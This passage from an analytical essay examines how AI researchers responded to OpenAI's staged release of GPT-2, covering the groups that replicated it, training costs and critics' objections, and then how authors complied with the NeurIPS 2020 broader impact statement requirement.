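The Grover team, Leahy, the Brown students and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud computing service. Google gave Leahy and the Brown students free time on its AI chips, called TPUs, for their main training runs through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme for researchers.

Leahy had almost given up because the chips he could use did not have enough memory for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the programme's staff asked him for feedback on the hardware, he mentioned that he was trying to build GPT-2 and would need a full "pod" of linked chips, and they offered him one. Leahy estimated that his project used about $43,000 worth of computing power, roughly fifty times what he spent himself.

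The Brown students reached the head of the programme through a contact at their university. They used $500,000 of free computing power, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted, because they trained ten models with different data and methods and the first was the best. Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of one training run at about $50,000, which is a fairer measure of how hard GPT-2 was to replicate. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could have replicated it for under $10,000. Zellers put the cost of the largest Grover model at $35,000.

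Gokaslan attributed Google's generosity to commercial motives. Engineers have to tailor a large model's code to a particular kind of chip, so a published model trained on TPUs makes it easier for the next group to use TPUs. Google was competing with NVIDIA, and for a while GPT-2 was easiest to train on Google's hardware. The programme's staff evidently expected disapproval. They kept supplying the chips but asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, to avoid a news story about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

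Google's free chips enlarged the group that had to coordinate. An undergraduate could not otherwise have afforded a $43,000 training run, so OpenAI's delay depended on the suppliers of computing power as well as the people who wrote the code. Google could have slowed replication by refusing to give the chips away, but it had a business reason to provide them. Within months, a different part of the company was withholding its own chatbot because of the risks. A norm among researchers would not have been enough to reach both parts of the company.

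### The groups compared

The table covers the eight groups that had models like GPT-2 before OpenAI published the full version.

| Group | Model it could have released | What it did | Reason given | Contact with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own GPT-2, spring 2019 | Withheld larger versions | Fairness to OpenAI | Its chief author on the subject commented on OpenAI's report |
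| Grover team | Largest Grover, May | Shared by email; public in September | Research on defences; later, that similar models were public | None before the first release, discussions afterwards |
| Leahy | Weak 1.5-billion model, June | Announced a release, then withheld | To support a norm of caution | Emailed OpenAI; call the next day |
| Facebook and Harvard | 1.4 billion, June | Withheld | None known | None known |
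| AI21 | Text generator, August | Published only the 345-million version | Respect for colleagues | None known |
| NVIDIA | 8.3 billion, August | Published code, withheld weights | Publicity, according to an OpenAI employee | None known |
| Brown students | 1.5 billion, August | Published | Replication was easy; detection needed large models | Technical questions unanswered |
| Salesforce | 1.6 billion, September | Published | Reproducibility and defence | None with the policy team before release |

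Five of the eight groups kept their largest models private until OpenAI's full release, and the Grover team did so until others had published. A single release defeats the delay, so this level of compliance was too low, though it would be respectable for many purposes. If the eight groups had decided independently, each would have needed about a 92% chance of holding back for a 50% chance that all eight would. At 75%, the rate if the Grover team counts as having complied, that chance is about 10%.

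The groups did not decide independently. The Brown students used Grover's code, and the Grover team cited other groups' releases when it published its largest model. The count also leaves out any group that built a model and never mentioned it. Including such groups would raise the rate of compliance, though some may never have wanted to publish.

### What the delay achieved

The largest GPT-2 had no public equivalent for 189 days. OpenAI released its own model 75 days later, so an equivalent was publicly available for more than a quarter of the time OpenAI withheld it. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its plan to provide a test case of staged release.

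A leak can also end a delay, even if no one replicates the model. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and someone leaked the weights within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). GPT-2's delay lasted 189 days without a leak, even though OpenAI had shared the larger versions with outside researchers.

Those researchers worked at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, and each group signed an agreement or used restricted access. The Cornell group asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2, which scored 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the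 full model. The Middlebury group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which it considered too low to rely on alone.

Solaiman's report divides potential abusers into three tiers: people with few skills or resources, people able to build a tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. OpenAI monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no sign that anyone in the lower two tiers was carrying it out. It had no reliable way to observe the top tier, the tier most able to train its own model.

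The benefit of the delay is hard to establish. OpenGPT-2 and CTRL had been public for weeks when OpenAI reported in November that it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. If nobody was trying to misuse such models, a group's decision to publish or withhold one had little effect on harm. The delay was more useful for the studies it allowed, though critics replied that more researchers could have done such work if OpenAI had published the model at once.

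### Whether coordination worked

On 20 August, OpenAI listed "Coordination is difficult, but possible" as the first lesson of its experiment. It noted that nobody had published a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also said that Hugging Face and the Grover team had adopted a similar approach. The Brown students published their model two days later.

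The timing was unlucky, but the claim had some basis, since more than five groups could have ended the delay and none did so for six months. However, OpenAI admitted that it often did not know whom to contact in other organisations, and according to Solaiman's report, it was largely unable to learn how far replication efforts had got. The two groups that published first had not discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy team. Contact may have encouraged restraint, as Leahy's case suggests, but groups already inclined to hold back were probably also more willing to talk. To address the problem, OpenAI proposed better communication between laboratories before they publish.

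Shevlane calls staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2, and notes that several groups followed OpenAI's lead while others knowingly undermined it. This describes the whole year better, because it counts the groups OpenAI never reached. But "success" here refers to the delay, and some of that delay would have occurred without any norm, because a capable group needed two months or more to build a model. Restraint by the Grover team, from late May, and by the companies that followed OpenAI accounts for perhaps the last three months.

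Even those three months do not show that the norm was binding. Hugging Face was being courteous, NVIDIA was reportedly avoiding bad press, and AI21 deferred to colleagues it disagreed with. These social pressures changed what the companies did. But the threat of bad publicity came from journalists and the public more than from other researchers, and it mattered less to students with no corporate reputation to protect.

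Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team when it withheld GPT-2, later came to suspect that releasing the model would have led to fewer replications. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, suspected that OpenAI had provoked people into building and publishing their own versions to prove it wrong. Leahy's remarks about forbidden things support this, as does the title of the Brown students' post, which ends "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used similar reasoning in a 2022 email to its board, quoted by Willison (2026), where he wrote that releasing a model "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models".

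Clark may be right about the number of replications, but that would not mean the delay failed. If OpenAI had published everything in February, anyone could have downloaded the model on the first day, and the number of later copies would have made no difference. The provocation matters more for the norm, since it suggests that some researchers saw OpenAI's restraint as a violation of openness that they ought to correct.

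The falling cost of training is a more serious problem for staged release. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and calculates that by 2024 the same job cost about $250. That is a 200-fold fall in five years, or nearly threefold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $50,000 to train would cost $10,000 about eighteen months later. Even if every group able to build GPT-2 in 2019 had held back, the number of people who had to be persuaded to do the same would have kept growing.

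## Why researchers objected to withholding GPT-2

As training became cheaper, OpenAI had more people to persuade, and many researchers already thought its decision was unjustified. Their objections concern the legitimacy of the proposed norm, meaning whether researchers thought its content and the way OpenAI introduced it gave them reason to follow it. One researcher quoted by Shevlane judged the two differently, tweeting that OpenAI was right to hold back the larger model but had explained itself badly, and to the wrong audience, the media.

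*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, described the reaction among academics who work on language as mostly but not entirely negative. Jeremy Howard co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai and had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2. The main response on Twitter and in the news was that OpenAI had staged a publicity stunt, though *The Hacker Learns to Trust* warned that Twitter and the news both favour anger. The evidence is mostly essays, tweets and interviews, which show what people argued but don't give a reliable count of how many agreed.

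### Whether GPT-2 was dangerous or only well publicised

Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, called GPT-2 good but mainstream work that any of tens of equally strong laboratories could be expected to match within a month or two. He argued that withholding it made sense only if OpenAI's technology was different from everyone else's. Lipton didn't deny the risk, having trained networks in 2015 that could fake product reviews in a particular reviewer's style. Anima Anandkumar, NVIDIA's director of machine learning research, was harsher, accusing OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait.

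Another researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was now dangerous because it had beaten the previous best perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles by 0.8. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that the size of the advance depended on the test. On the Wikipedia articles, perplexity had fallen only from 18.3 to 17.48, though GPT-2, unlike the earlier model, had no special training for them. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict a word, perplexity had fallen from 99 to 8.6, compared with roughly 1 to 2 for humans.

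Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, agreed that OpenAI had no new algorithm and had "just" scaled up earlier work. But Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, remembered searching the output of his own dialogue systems in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. He thought that finding out how good a larger model would be was itself a contribution. This is a good answer to the claim that an incremental method cannot be dangerous, because misuse depends on what a model can do, not its originality. It doesn't answer Lipton's point that many other laboratories could soon do the same.

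The accusation that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to gain influence and money is harder to settle. Lowe admitted that outsiders could not know whether it was true, and that a non-profit had even more to gain from publicity because publicity could attract donations. He believed OpenAI partly because he knew the people involved, but readers who don't know them can't rely on that reason. He also argued that the issue deserved attention even if greed was the motive.

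Shevlane explains that a laboratory that withholds a model will almost always attract suspicion. To justify the decision, it has to say that the model can do something new, which is also how researchers claim credit for their work. University researchers already thought that company laboratories got too much credit through better marketing, so they took a warning about a model as self-promotion.

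A company might exaggerate a risk to justify secrecy, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. She proposes that the company disclose what the system can do and why it is withholding it, so that others can judge the reasons and publicly criticise bad ones. OpenAI did some of this. Lowe noted that it published hundreds of unselected samples and said how many attempts each showcased sample had taken. But Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, pointed out that OpenAI had also chosen the unicorn opening for GPT-2 to continue, and that nonsense is less noticeable in a story about talking unicorns. GPT-2's continuation implied in one sentence that the animals had a single horn and in the next that they had four.

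### Access for other researchers

Zhang also argued that researchers need to be able to check each other's claims. People would believe OpenAI without seeing the model only because its earlier work had been open, and less honest groups might use the same excuse. EFF, a digital rights non-profit, complained in February 2019 that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks rather than a rigorous assessment. Without the model, independent researchers could not study those risks or look for ways to reduce them. EFF also defended the norm of openness, which it thought gave private laboratories a social incentive to publish work they would otherwise withhold.

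The cost fell unevenly. In VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, Anandkumar said that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from replicating it. (NVIDIA withheld the weights of its own, larger model that August.)

OpenAI responded by sharing the model with its four outside partners. Zelikman likewise favoured giving it to non-profit institutions under contract for specific research. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help detect machine-written text but had no idea how someone might use it to topple a government, so OpenAI needed disinformation experts for that.

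Giving only four groups access to GPT-2 was too restrictive, though the point about expertise is fair. According to Rowan Zellers, OpenAI offered his colleagues at the University of Washington only a remote demonstration of one of the smaller versions, with no weights and no control over how the program chose among likely words. They concluded that they couldn't do their research with it and built Grover instead. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get access. These tight restrictions encouraged the replication that OpenAI was trying to delay.

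### Whether delay was futile

Howard estimated that replicating GPT-2 would cost around $50,000, though trial and error might double that. OpenAI's previous model had trained on eight graphics chips for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so he assumed it would need eighty chips for a month. A server with eight chips rented for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, and training would take ten of them. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy one eight-chip machine for about $20,000.

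Critics took figures like these as proof that withholding GPT-2 was pointless. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Howard thought replication would probably take at least a couple of months and considered that useful breathing room. The Grover project showed that both were about right on how long the work would take, but no public model matched the full GPT-2 for six months.

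When a reader pointed out under Lipton's essay that OpenAI had expected others to replicate GPT-2 and only wanted time for discussion, Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion. By then he objected to OpenAI's procedure as well as the delay, which he thought was futile.

Some researchers made much broader claims of futility. A doctoral student told Shevlane that nobody can hold back technological progress, citing the atomic bomb as an example. Another expected everything he worked on to be "pretty harmful" but said that someone else would do it if he didn't. Three Salesforce researchers, in a paper that accompanied the release of CTRL, argued that scientists can't be expected to step outside the momentum of their own work and regulate themselves. Shevlane finds this arguably circular, since the company used researchers' supposed inability to restrain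 themselves as a reason not to restrain itself.

The same paper put the cost of training GPT-2 at $250,000, well above Howard's figure, and the cost of adapting Google's model BERT to a question-answering task at $3. The Salesforce researchers took this as evidence that a model's effects depend mainly on what people do with it after release. The OpenAI policy employee used similar figures to argue the opposite, that a laboratory that spends heavily on training and then uploads the weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use the model. The employee's conclusion is more convincing as long as training is expensive. GPT-3 took more than 100 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and replicating it took much longer.

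### Whether publishing helps defenders

In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details. A zero-day is an attack that exploits a flaw nobody has had time to fix. Howard compared the sudden release of a powerful language model to a zero-day, and did not want to promote a norm that such threats were acceptable in AI. OpenAI had itself called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security industry's term for waiting until a flaw is fixed.

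EFF rejected the comparison to responsible disclosure in computer security. A security researcher who finds a flaw warns the company that makes the software so that it can fix the flaw, but no company could fix society's vulnerability to fake news. Responsible disclosure also ends in publication, and in February OpenAI had given no date for releasing the full model.

Howard took the case for release seriously too. He thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government, which could easily afford $100,000. The only practical defence, he believed, was for many people to have the same tools, so they could spot disinformation and counter it. His conclusion on whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know."

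Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that awareness protects people only from the deceptive kind, because people who know about Photoshop doubt photographs. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people then knew it was possible. Zhang therefore wanted as many people as possible to know what GPT-2 could do.

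Zelikman replied that people mostly use pictures to reinforce what they say in words, so they would lose far more by learning to distrust text than by learning to distrust pictures. Websites could verify every user, but that would threaten anonymity, and people who trusted only those they knew would end up in echo chambers. He was most worried about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Investigators had caught one campaign of fake comments to an American regulator because the comments followed nearly identical templates, and a language model could make each one different. Readers in 2019 were also not very sceptical. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* cites a Cornell analysis in which more than 70% of people who read GPT-2's text found it credible as a *New York Times* article.

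Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, turned this dispute into a general question: does publishing a piece of research help attackers or defenders more? Their answer depends largely on two things:

- **Who would have the knowledge anyway.** If attackers would soon discover it for themselves, publishing gives them little. If defenders already have it, publishing adds little to defence.
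- **Whether an adequate defence exists.** Defenders gain from knowing about a weakness only if they can do something about it.

Publishing a software flaw often favours defence, because the maker can then send users a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking that it held for their field. When someone uses a language model to deceive people, the weakness is in how those people decide what to believe, and nobody can patch that. Detectors help only in part, since websites would have to pay to run them and users would have to accept them. The argument shows only that researchers can't assume publishing AI research usually favours defence, and leaves open whether it usually favours attackers.

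Shevlane asked Zellers, who had published detectors along with Grover, why releasing a text generator with its detector would be safer when releasing 1,000 machine guns with 1,000 bulletproof vests would plainly be dangerous. Zellers agreed that he wouldn't give everyone a machine gun but said that researchers should have them, to work on better defences. That is a reasonable argument for giving the model to researchers, but not for putting it online for anyone to download.

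### Who heard first and who decided

OpenAI told selected journalists about GPT-2 in advance, under embargo, and gave a few of them access to the full model. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* calls the advance email fairly normal. The headlines were more unusual, including the *Guardian*'s "Brace for the robot apocalypse". Researchers complained on Twitter that reporters had learned of the work before other scientists. Many also feared that exaggerated claims would eventually lead to a backlash and a loss of funding, and one compared such claims to running up credit card debt.

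In OpenAI's defence, it also needed to reach people other than researchers. It wanted governments to start monitoring the effects of such models, and its staff doubted that AI researchers alone could solve the problem of misuse. This justifies telling journalists about the model early, but not letting them try it when academics could not.

EFF doubted that any single organisation could objectively assess the ethical and policy effects of its own work, and wanted researchers from universities and companies to agree on a process before anyone decided to withhold work. Lowe, who defended OpenAI, also thought inviting feedback by email was not enough. He proposed a workshop at a major conference and a safety checklist for authors. He also criticised prominent researchers for their sarcasm, which he thought taught newcomers to dismiss the subject.

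Crootof describes OpenAI as a "norm entrepreneur", someone who promotes a norm that others have yet to accept. She credits its decision to withhold GPT-2 with starting a much-needed discussion. If every laboratory had waited for consensus, perhaps none would have acted, because the field had no body that could declare a consensus. But OpenAI could have gone first and still consulted outside researchers before the announcement. Salesforce did consult others about CTRL, but this did little to make the process more open. Staff at the Partnership on AI supplied questions to consider but made no recommendation, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

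### Practice for more dangerous models

One defence of OpenAI applied even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that if laboratories did not start changing their publication norms while it still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready five years later, when it would be very important. Zelikman also thought it best to set expectations on a low-stakes case before harder ones arrived. Buck Shlegeris had persuaded Connor Leahy with much the same argument.

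If a lab practises withholding models on a mild case, people who think the alarm was false may ignore the next one. In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and predicted that the field would eventually have to deal with publication norms. But the headlines were about the danger, so critics judged the decision mainly on whether GPT-2 was dangerous.

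Later evidence suggests that OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse to expect but premature in applying the warning to GPT-2. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it adopted generative AI, and that readers found its articles as persuasive as before. Jack Clark, in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), compared OpenAI to a financial trader who is right about what will happen but wrong about when.

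### Which objections would apply to other norms

A few researchers opposed restraint of any kind. The most senior researcher at a large company laboratory told Shevlane that he couldn't think of a model that would do more harm than good, because knowledge is beneficial in the end. Shevlane replies that a trained model is also a tool, which its makers can use without understanding how it works. A professor who also worked at a large technology company said that even a pen can be a weapon, and that society determines whether a technology does harm.

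The other objections depend on facts about GPT-2 or on OpenAI's conduct, so a different proposal could avoid them.

| Objection | What it opposes | What could have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is always beneficial on balance | Any restraint | Nothing |
| Someone else will always build it | Any restraint | Nothing, unless others also hold back |
| GPT-2 is too ordinary to be dangerous | This restraint | A more capable model or better evidence of risk |
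| GPT-2 is too cheap to replicate | This restraint | A model that costs far more to train |
| Academics can't check or study the model | This restraint | Wider access for vetted researchers |
| Defenders need the model | This restraint, or any if everyone counts as a defender | Access for people working on defences |
| OpenAI sought publicity and told journalists first | How OpenAI decided | Briefing researchers first |
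| One company decided alone | How OpenAI decided | An open process involving other institutions |

Only objections to all restraint count directly against future publication norms, and most of the best-known critics rejected OpenAI's proposal without ruling out a different one. Zhang accepted strict controls on destructive technologies, and a short delay for GPT-2 if OpenAI committed to a release date. EFF asked that academics, at minimum, be given access, and Lipton wanted a serious public discussion of the risks.

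Some people who disliked restraint altogether may have complained about the press coverage because that was easier than objecting to restraint itself. Their statements from 2019 cannot show whether this was their reason. In 2020, NeurIPS, an institution researchers run themselves, asked them to consider harm, and their response is a better test.

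## How authors responded to the NeurIPS 2020 impact statement

Nearly everyone who submitted a paper to NeurIPS in 2020 included the newly required impact statement, and most seem to have written it quickly. Their compliance doesn't show whether they agreed with the requirement.

### From a blog post to a conference rule

The idea dated from March 2018, when Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained in a blog post, *It's Time to Do Something*, that computing researchers routinely described the benefits of their work and ignored the harm. They compared this to medical researchers writing about treatments without mentioning side effects. The twelve authors belonged to a new academy within the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists. In *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018), several researchers told Axios that advances in AI and the 2016 American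 election had together made the problem urgent.

Hecht and colleagues wanted to use peer review as a gate. Their proposal had three parts:

- Reviewers would make authors discuss all reasonable impacts, good and bad, and support what they said with evidence.
- Reviewers would reject a paper that misrepresented its impacts. One example was a program that predicts illness from people's social media posts, in a paper that ignored privacy.
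- Conferences could still publish work that did more harm than good, but a researcher who kept choosing such projects should find it harder to get a job or tenure, as a plagiarist does.

To decide which impacts were "reasonable", they suggested starting with any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. Reviewers could apply the rule to the next paper they received, without waiting for a conference to act. The proposal had much of what a binding norm needs: a stated duty, thousands of reviewers with the means to enforce it, and the threat of both rejection and a loss of standing for offenders.

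In 2019, researchers on Twitter began to attack particular papers after conferences had accepted them. One paper at that year's NeurIPS described a program that generated pictures of faces from voice recordings. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Google, objected that the program treated gender as a biological measurement and that someone could use it for surveillance. Two papers at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, drew similar complaints, one for a program that predicted prison sentences and the other for a program that wrote comments on news articles. Eric Horvitz, then head of Microsoft's research laboratories, helped add a warning about political manipulation to the paper on news comments.

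At least two well-known researchers mistakenly attacked a paper for guessing people's politics from their faces, then withdrew the criticism when they learned that it classified news outlets by the photographs those outlets published. By Merton's test, this kind of anger is a sign that the authors had violated an obligation, but not clearly an obligation to discuss consequences. Hanna thought the voice-to-face research should not exist, and a paragraph about its risks would not have answered that objection.

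### What the rule required

In February 2020, NeurIPS published a new call for papers that required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", including ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Ofer (2020) reproduced the passage on the LessWrong forum in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. Authors had to discuss both good and bad outcomes. The organisers explained that the field's growing influence obliged researchers to think about misuse and failure as well as useful products.

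The official guidance was only a few sentences long. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said that the statement would not count towards the eight-page limit. Authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. NeurIPS gave theorists the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" to use. For applied papers, it supplied three sentence openings, covering benefits, negative consequences and what might happen if the system failed. It also linked to Hecht's advice, a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI and one example paper.

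One commenter under Ofer's post predicted that, without guidance on how to analyse consequences, people would "think of wildly different things". Another expected some "fluff" but thought the requirement might gradually make concern about safety more respectable.

NeurIPS did not adopt the penalty that Hecht and colleagues had proposed, and assured authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) required reviewers to say whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact (yes, no or partially), but did not explain how the answer would affect the decision. Reviewers could separately flag a paper for ethics review, which could lead to rejection if the research itself was harmful.

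### How many complied and how much they wrote

About 9% of submissions had no impact statement, according to the conference chairs, as cited by Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021). Accepted papers had to include one in the final version, so every paper published at NeurIPS that year had a statement, even if it was only "Not applicable".

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 published papers. To find out how many authors had opted out, they assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and read the 361 shorter statements. They classed 185 papers, or 10%, as opting out. This included 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous, such as one whose authors foresaw no impacts beyond those "well understood by now". Counting none of the ambiguous statements would have given about 7%, and counting all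 of them about 11%, so their judgement calls made little difference.

The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. Half were 138 words or shorter. Length and opt-outs both varied with the subject:

| Main subject area | Papers | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
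| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement of some kind, even though NeurIPS had said that very theoretical papers could omit one. The authors' affiliation made less difference. The opt-out rate was 11% for papers from universities and 7% for papers written entirely by company researchers, though only eight company papers opted out.

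OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had the longest statement, which covered misuse, fairness and energy use in 4,337 words. Some of the paper's authors had joined it mainly to do this analysis, which few university groups could have afforded. Statements in computer vision papers averaged 166 words, slightly below the conference average, although researchers had spent the previous year arguing about facial analysis programs.

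Word count is a crude measure of effort, and a short statement can be good. The dataset also leaves out the four-fifths of submissions that NeurIPS did not publish. But Ashurst had helped write the guide that NeurIPS recommended, so she had no obvious reason to make the results look worse than they were.

### What authors wrote about

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents into themes. Bias came up in 24% of them, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. The environment and the interpretability of models' decisions each came up in 10%, and labour in 6%. The low figure for labour is surprising, because job losses from automation were one of the main examples in the 2018 proposal. Authors mostly raised problems that machine learning researchers already studied and could suggest technical remedies for.

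Many authors also emphasised the benefits. Some left out negative consequences or mentioned them only briefly, and others discussed effects on their own research area but not on society. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" in every statement and found an average of 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. The real gap is probably larger, because an author who mentions a use in healthcare, for example, is usually claiming a benefit without using a synonym of "positive".

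The best figures on whom authors held responsible come from 2021, when NeurIPS encouraged a discussion of negative impacts but no longer required one. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, read 231 of these discussions. In 14% of them, authors wrote about malicious users, and in 18% they warned against using the method for the wrong task or in the wrong setting. They proposed a way to reduce the harm in only 11%, and put one into practice in five papers (2%). These authors had chosen to write about harm, so those who were required to in 2020 are unlikely to have done much better.

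Harm often does depend on the user, since the inventor of a general method has little control over what others do with it. But a warning to unnamed users requires nothing of the author and gives no particular person a task. It also fits Shevlane's observation that researchers who give their work away can disclaim responsibility for what follows.

### Two papers answering the same prompt

Suppose NeurIPS received two papers in June 2020. One proves that a common method of training neural networks needs fewer steps than anyone had shown. The other describes a program that uses hospital records to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

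Theorists could meet the requirement by copying NeurIPS's nine-word sentence. They had a fair case for doing so, because a proof has no application of its own. But engineers use the same training method for translation, medical imaging and surveillance, so making it faster helps all three a little. The exemption therefore covered not only work that would affect nobody but also work so general that it could affect almost everybody.

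The medical team can complete the three sentences for applied papers. It could write that doctors may treat patients sooner, that hospitals may come to depend on the program and overlook patients it fails to flag, and that the program may be less accurate for groups who seldom appear in the records. These statements are sensible, and a reviewer would probably answer "yes" to the question about adequacy, but they would be equally true of a program that predicts heart attacks.

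To write something specific to sepsis, the team would have to measure the program's error rate for each group of patients. That might take days, and the team would get the same "yes" without doing it. If the rate were high for one group, a reviewer could also treat that as a weakness in the method.

### What authors thought of the requirement

The main evidence on opinion is a small online survey by two researchers at Element AI, a company in Montreal. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, circulated it through email lists, Slack channels and social media and received 50 responses. About 72% of respondents were academics, and a third were graduate students. Of the 50, 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year, and the results on how people wrote their statements appear to come from this group:

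- 83.8% (31 people) wrote the statement with their co-authors and no outside help.
- A large majority spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one.
- 43.2% (16 people) were confident or very confident that their statement met the requirement.
- More than three-quarters believed that reviewers had ignored the statements entirely.
- Almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would decide whether a statement was adequate.

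Respondents were divided on whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, with 56% against and 44% in favour. Self-described theorists split equally. Early- and mid-career researchers were more favourable than students or senior researchers. The question was about the framing, so the 56% includes people who wanted authors to consider ethics in some other way. Respondents generally seemed to feel that somebody should assess impact, but they did not agree on who should do it or how.

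The survey can't establish whether most authors were for or against the framing. Its 50 respondents chose to answer, and those with strong opinions had more reason to. Even a random sample of that size with the same result would have put the share against the framing anywhere from about 42% to 70%. The survey is better evidence that both views were common and that some authors wrote statements without believing in them. One respondent admitted to not being "particularly rigorous about it", while another valued the requirement because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

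### The complaints and the replies

One respondent called the statement "one more burden" on researchers who were already overworked. The organisers had tried to limit the burden by exempting statements from the page limit, and the statements people actually wrote took an hour or two, which is little compared with the months that go into a paper. But in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) accept that a good statement takes much longer, and that authors facing a deadline will spend the time on the paper instead. They expect statements to take less effort as better guidance becomes available. In the survey, 92% of respondents said that examples would help.

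Other authors felt unqualified to write the statement. Prunkl and colleagues take this concern seriously, noting that nobody would ask ethicists to add a statement on whether a computer could feasibly carry out their ideas about fairness. But they reply that technical researchers know the limits of their own methods and can often see the likely applications before anyone else does. They recommend training and a pool of ethics experts whom authors could consult. Jessica Hullman was still discussing the complaint in 2024, in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*.

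One respondent, who thought the whole exercise was speculation, wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Hecht and colleagues had anticipated this objection in 2018, pointing out that authors already speculate when they claim their work will benefit society, and that some harms are easy to foresee, such as the effect of self-driving vehicles on drivers' jobs. This is a strong reply to anyone who opens a paper with promises about curing disease, but it doesn't apply to theorists who promise no benefits, for whom NeurIPS had provided the exemption.

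Another objection is that the individual paper is the wrong place to deal with harm, because reducing it takes companies, governments and the people affected as well as researchers. Prunkl and colleagues worry that the requirement might suggest that technical researchers are the best judges of their own work. They add that it applies only once the project is complete, whereas research on human subjects needs a board's approval before it starts. They think the statements may still influence what researchers choose to do next, and that a large collection of them would show policymakers which risks the field recognises. The 2020 statements have been useful as such a record, since they revealed how few authors thought about labour.

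Authors also had an incentive to be bland. A candid account of a serious risk could embarrass an employer or expose it to legal trouble, and nobody rewarded authors for writing one. Prunkl and colleagues suggest awarding prizes for good statements, encouraging authors to cite them, and giving them some weight in peer review. Hecht and colleagues discouraged stock phrases but thought even these would be better than saying nothing about harm. Prunkl and colleagues put more emphasis on the risk that a shallow exercise could make matters worse, by teaching researchers that ethics is a formality and giving readers a false sense of security. Nobody has measured whether it did, and the low effort authors made is compatible with either view.

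Both groups wanted researchers to discuss the requirement publicly. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* describes a day of panels on impact statements and publication norms that the Partnership on AI co-hosted at the conference in December. By then authors had been subject to the rule for most of a year. The conference had a better claim than OpenAI to speak for researchers, but too much of the debate about impact statements came after it had decided to require them.

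### What compliance with little effort shows about a norm

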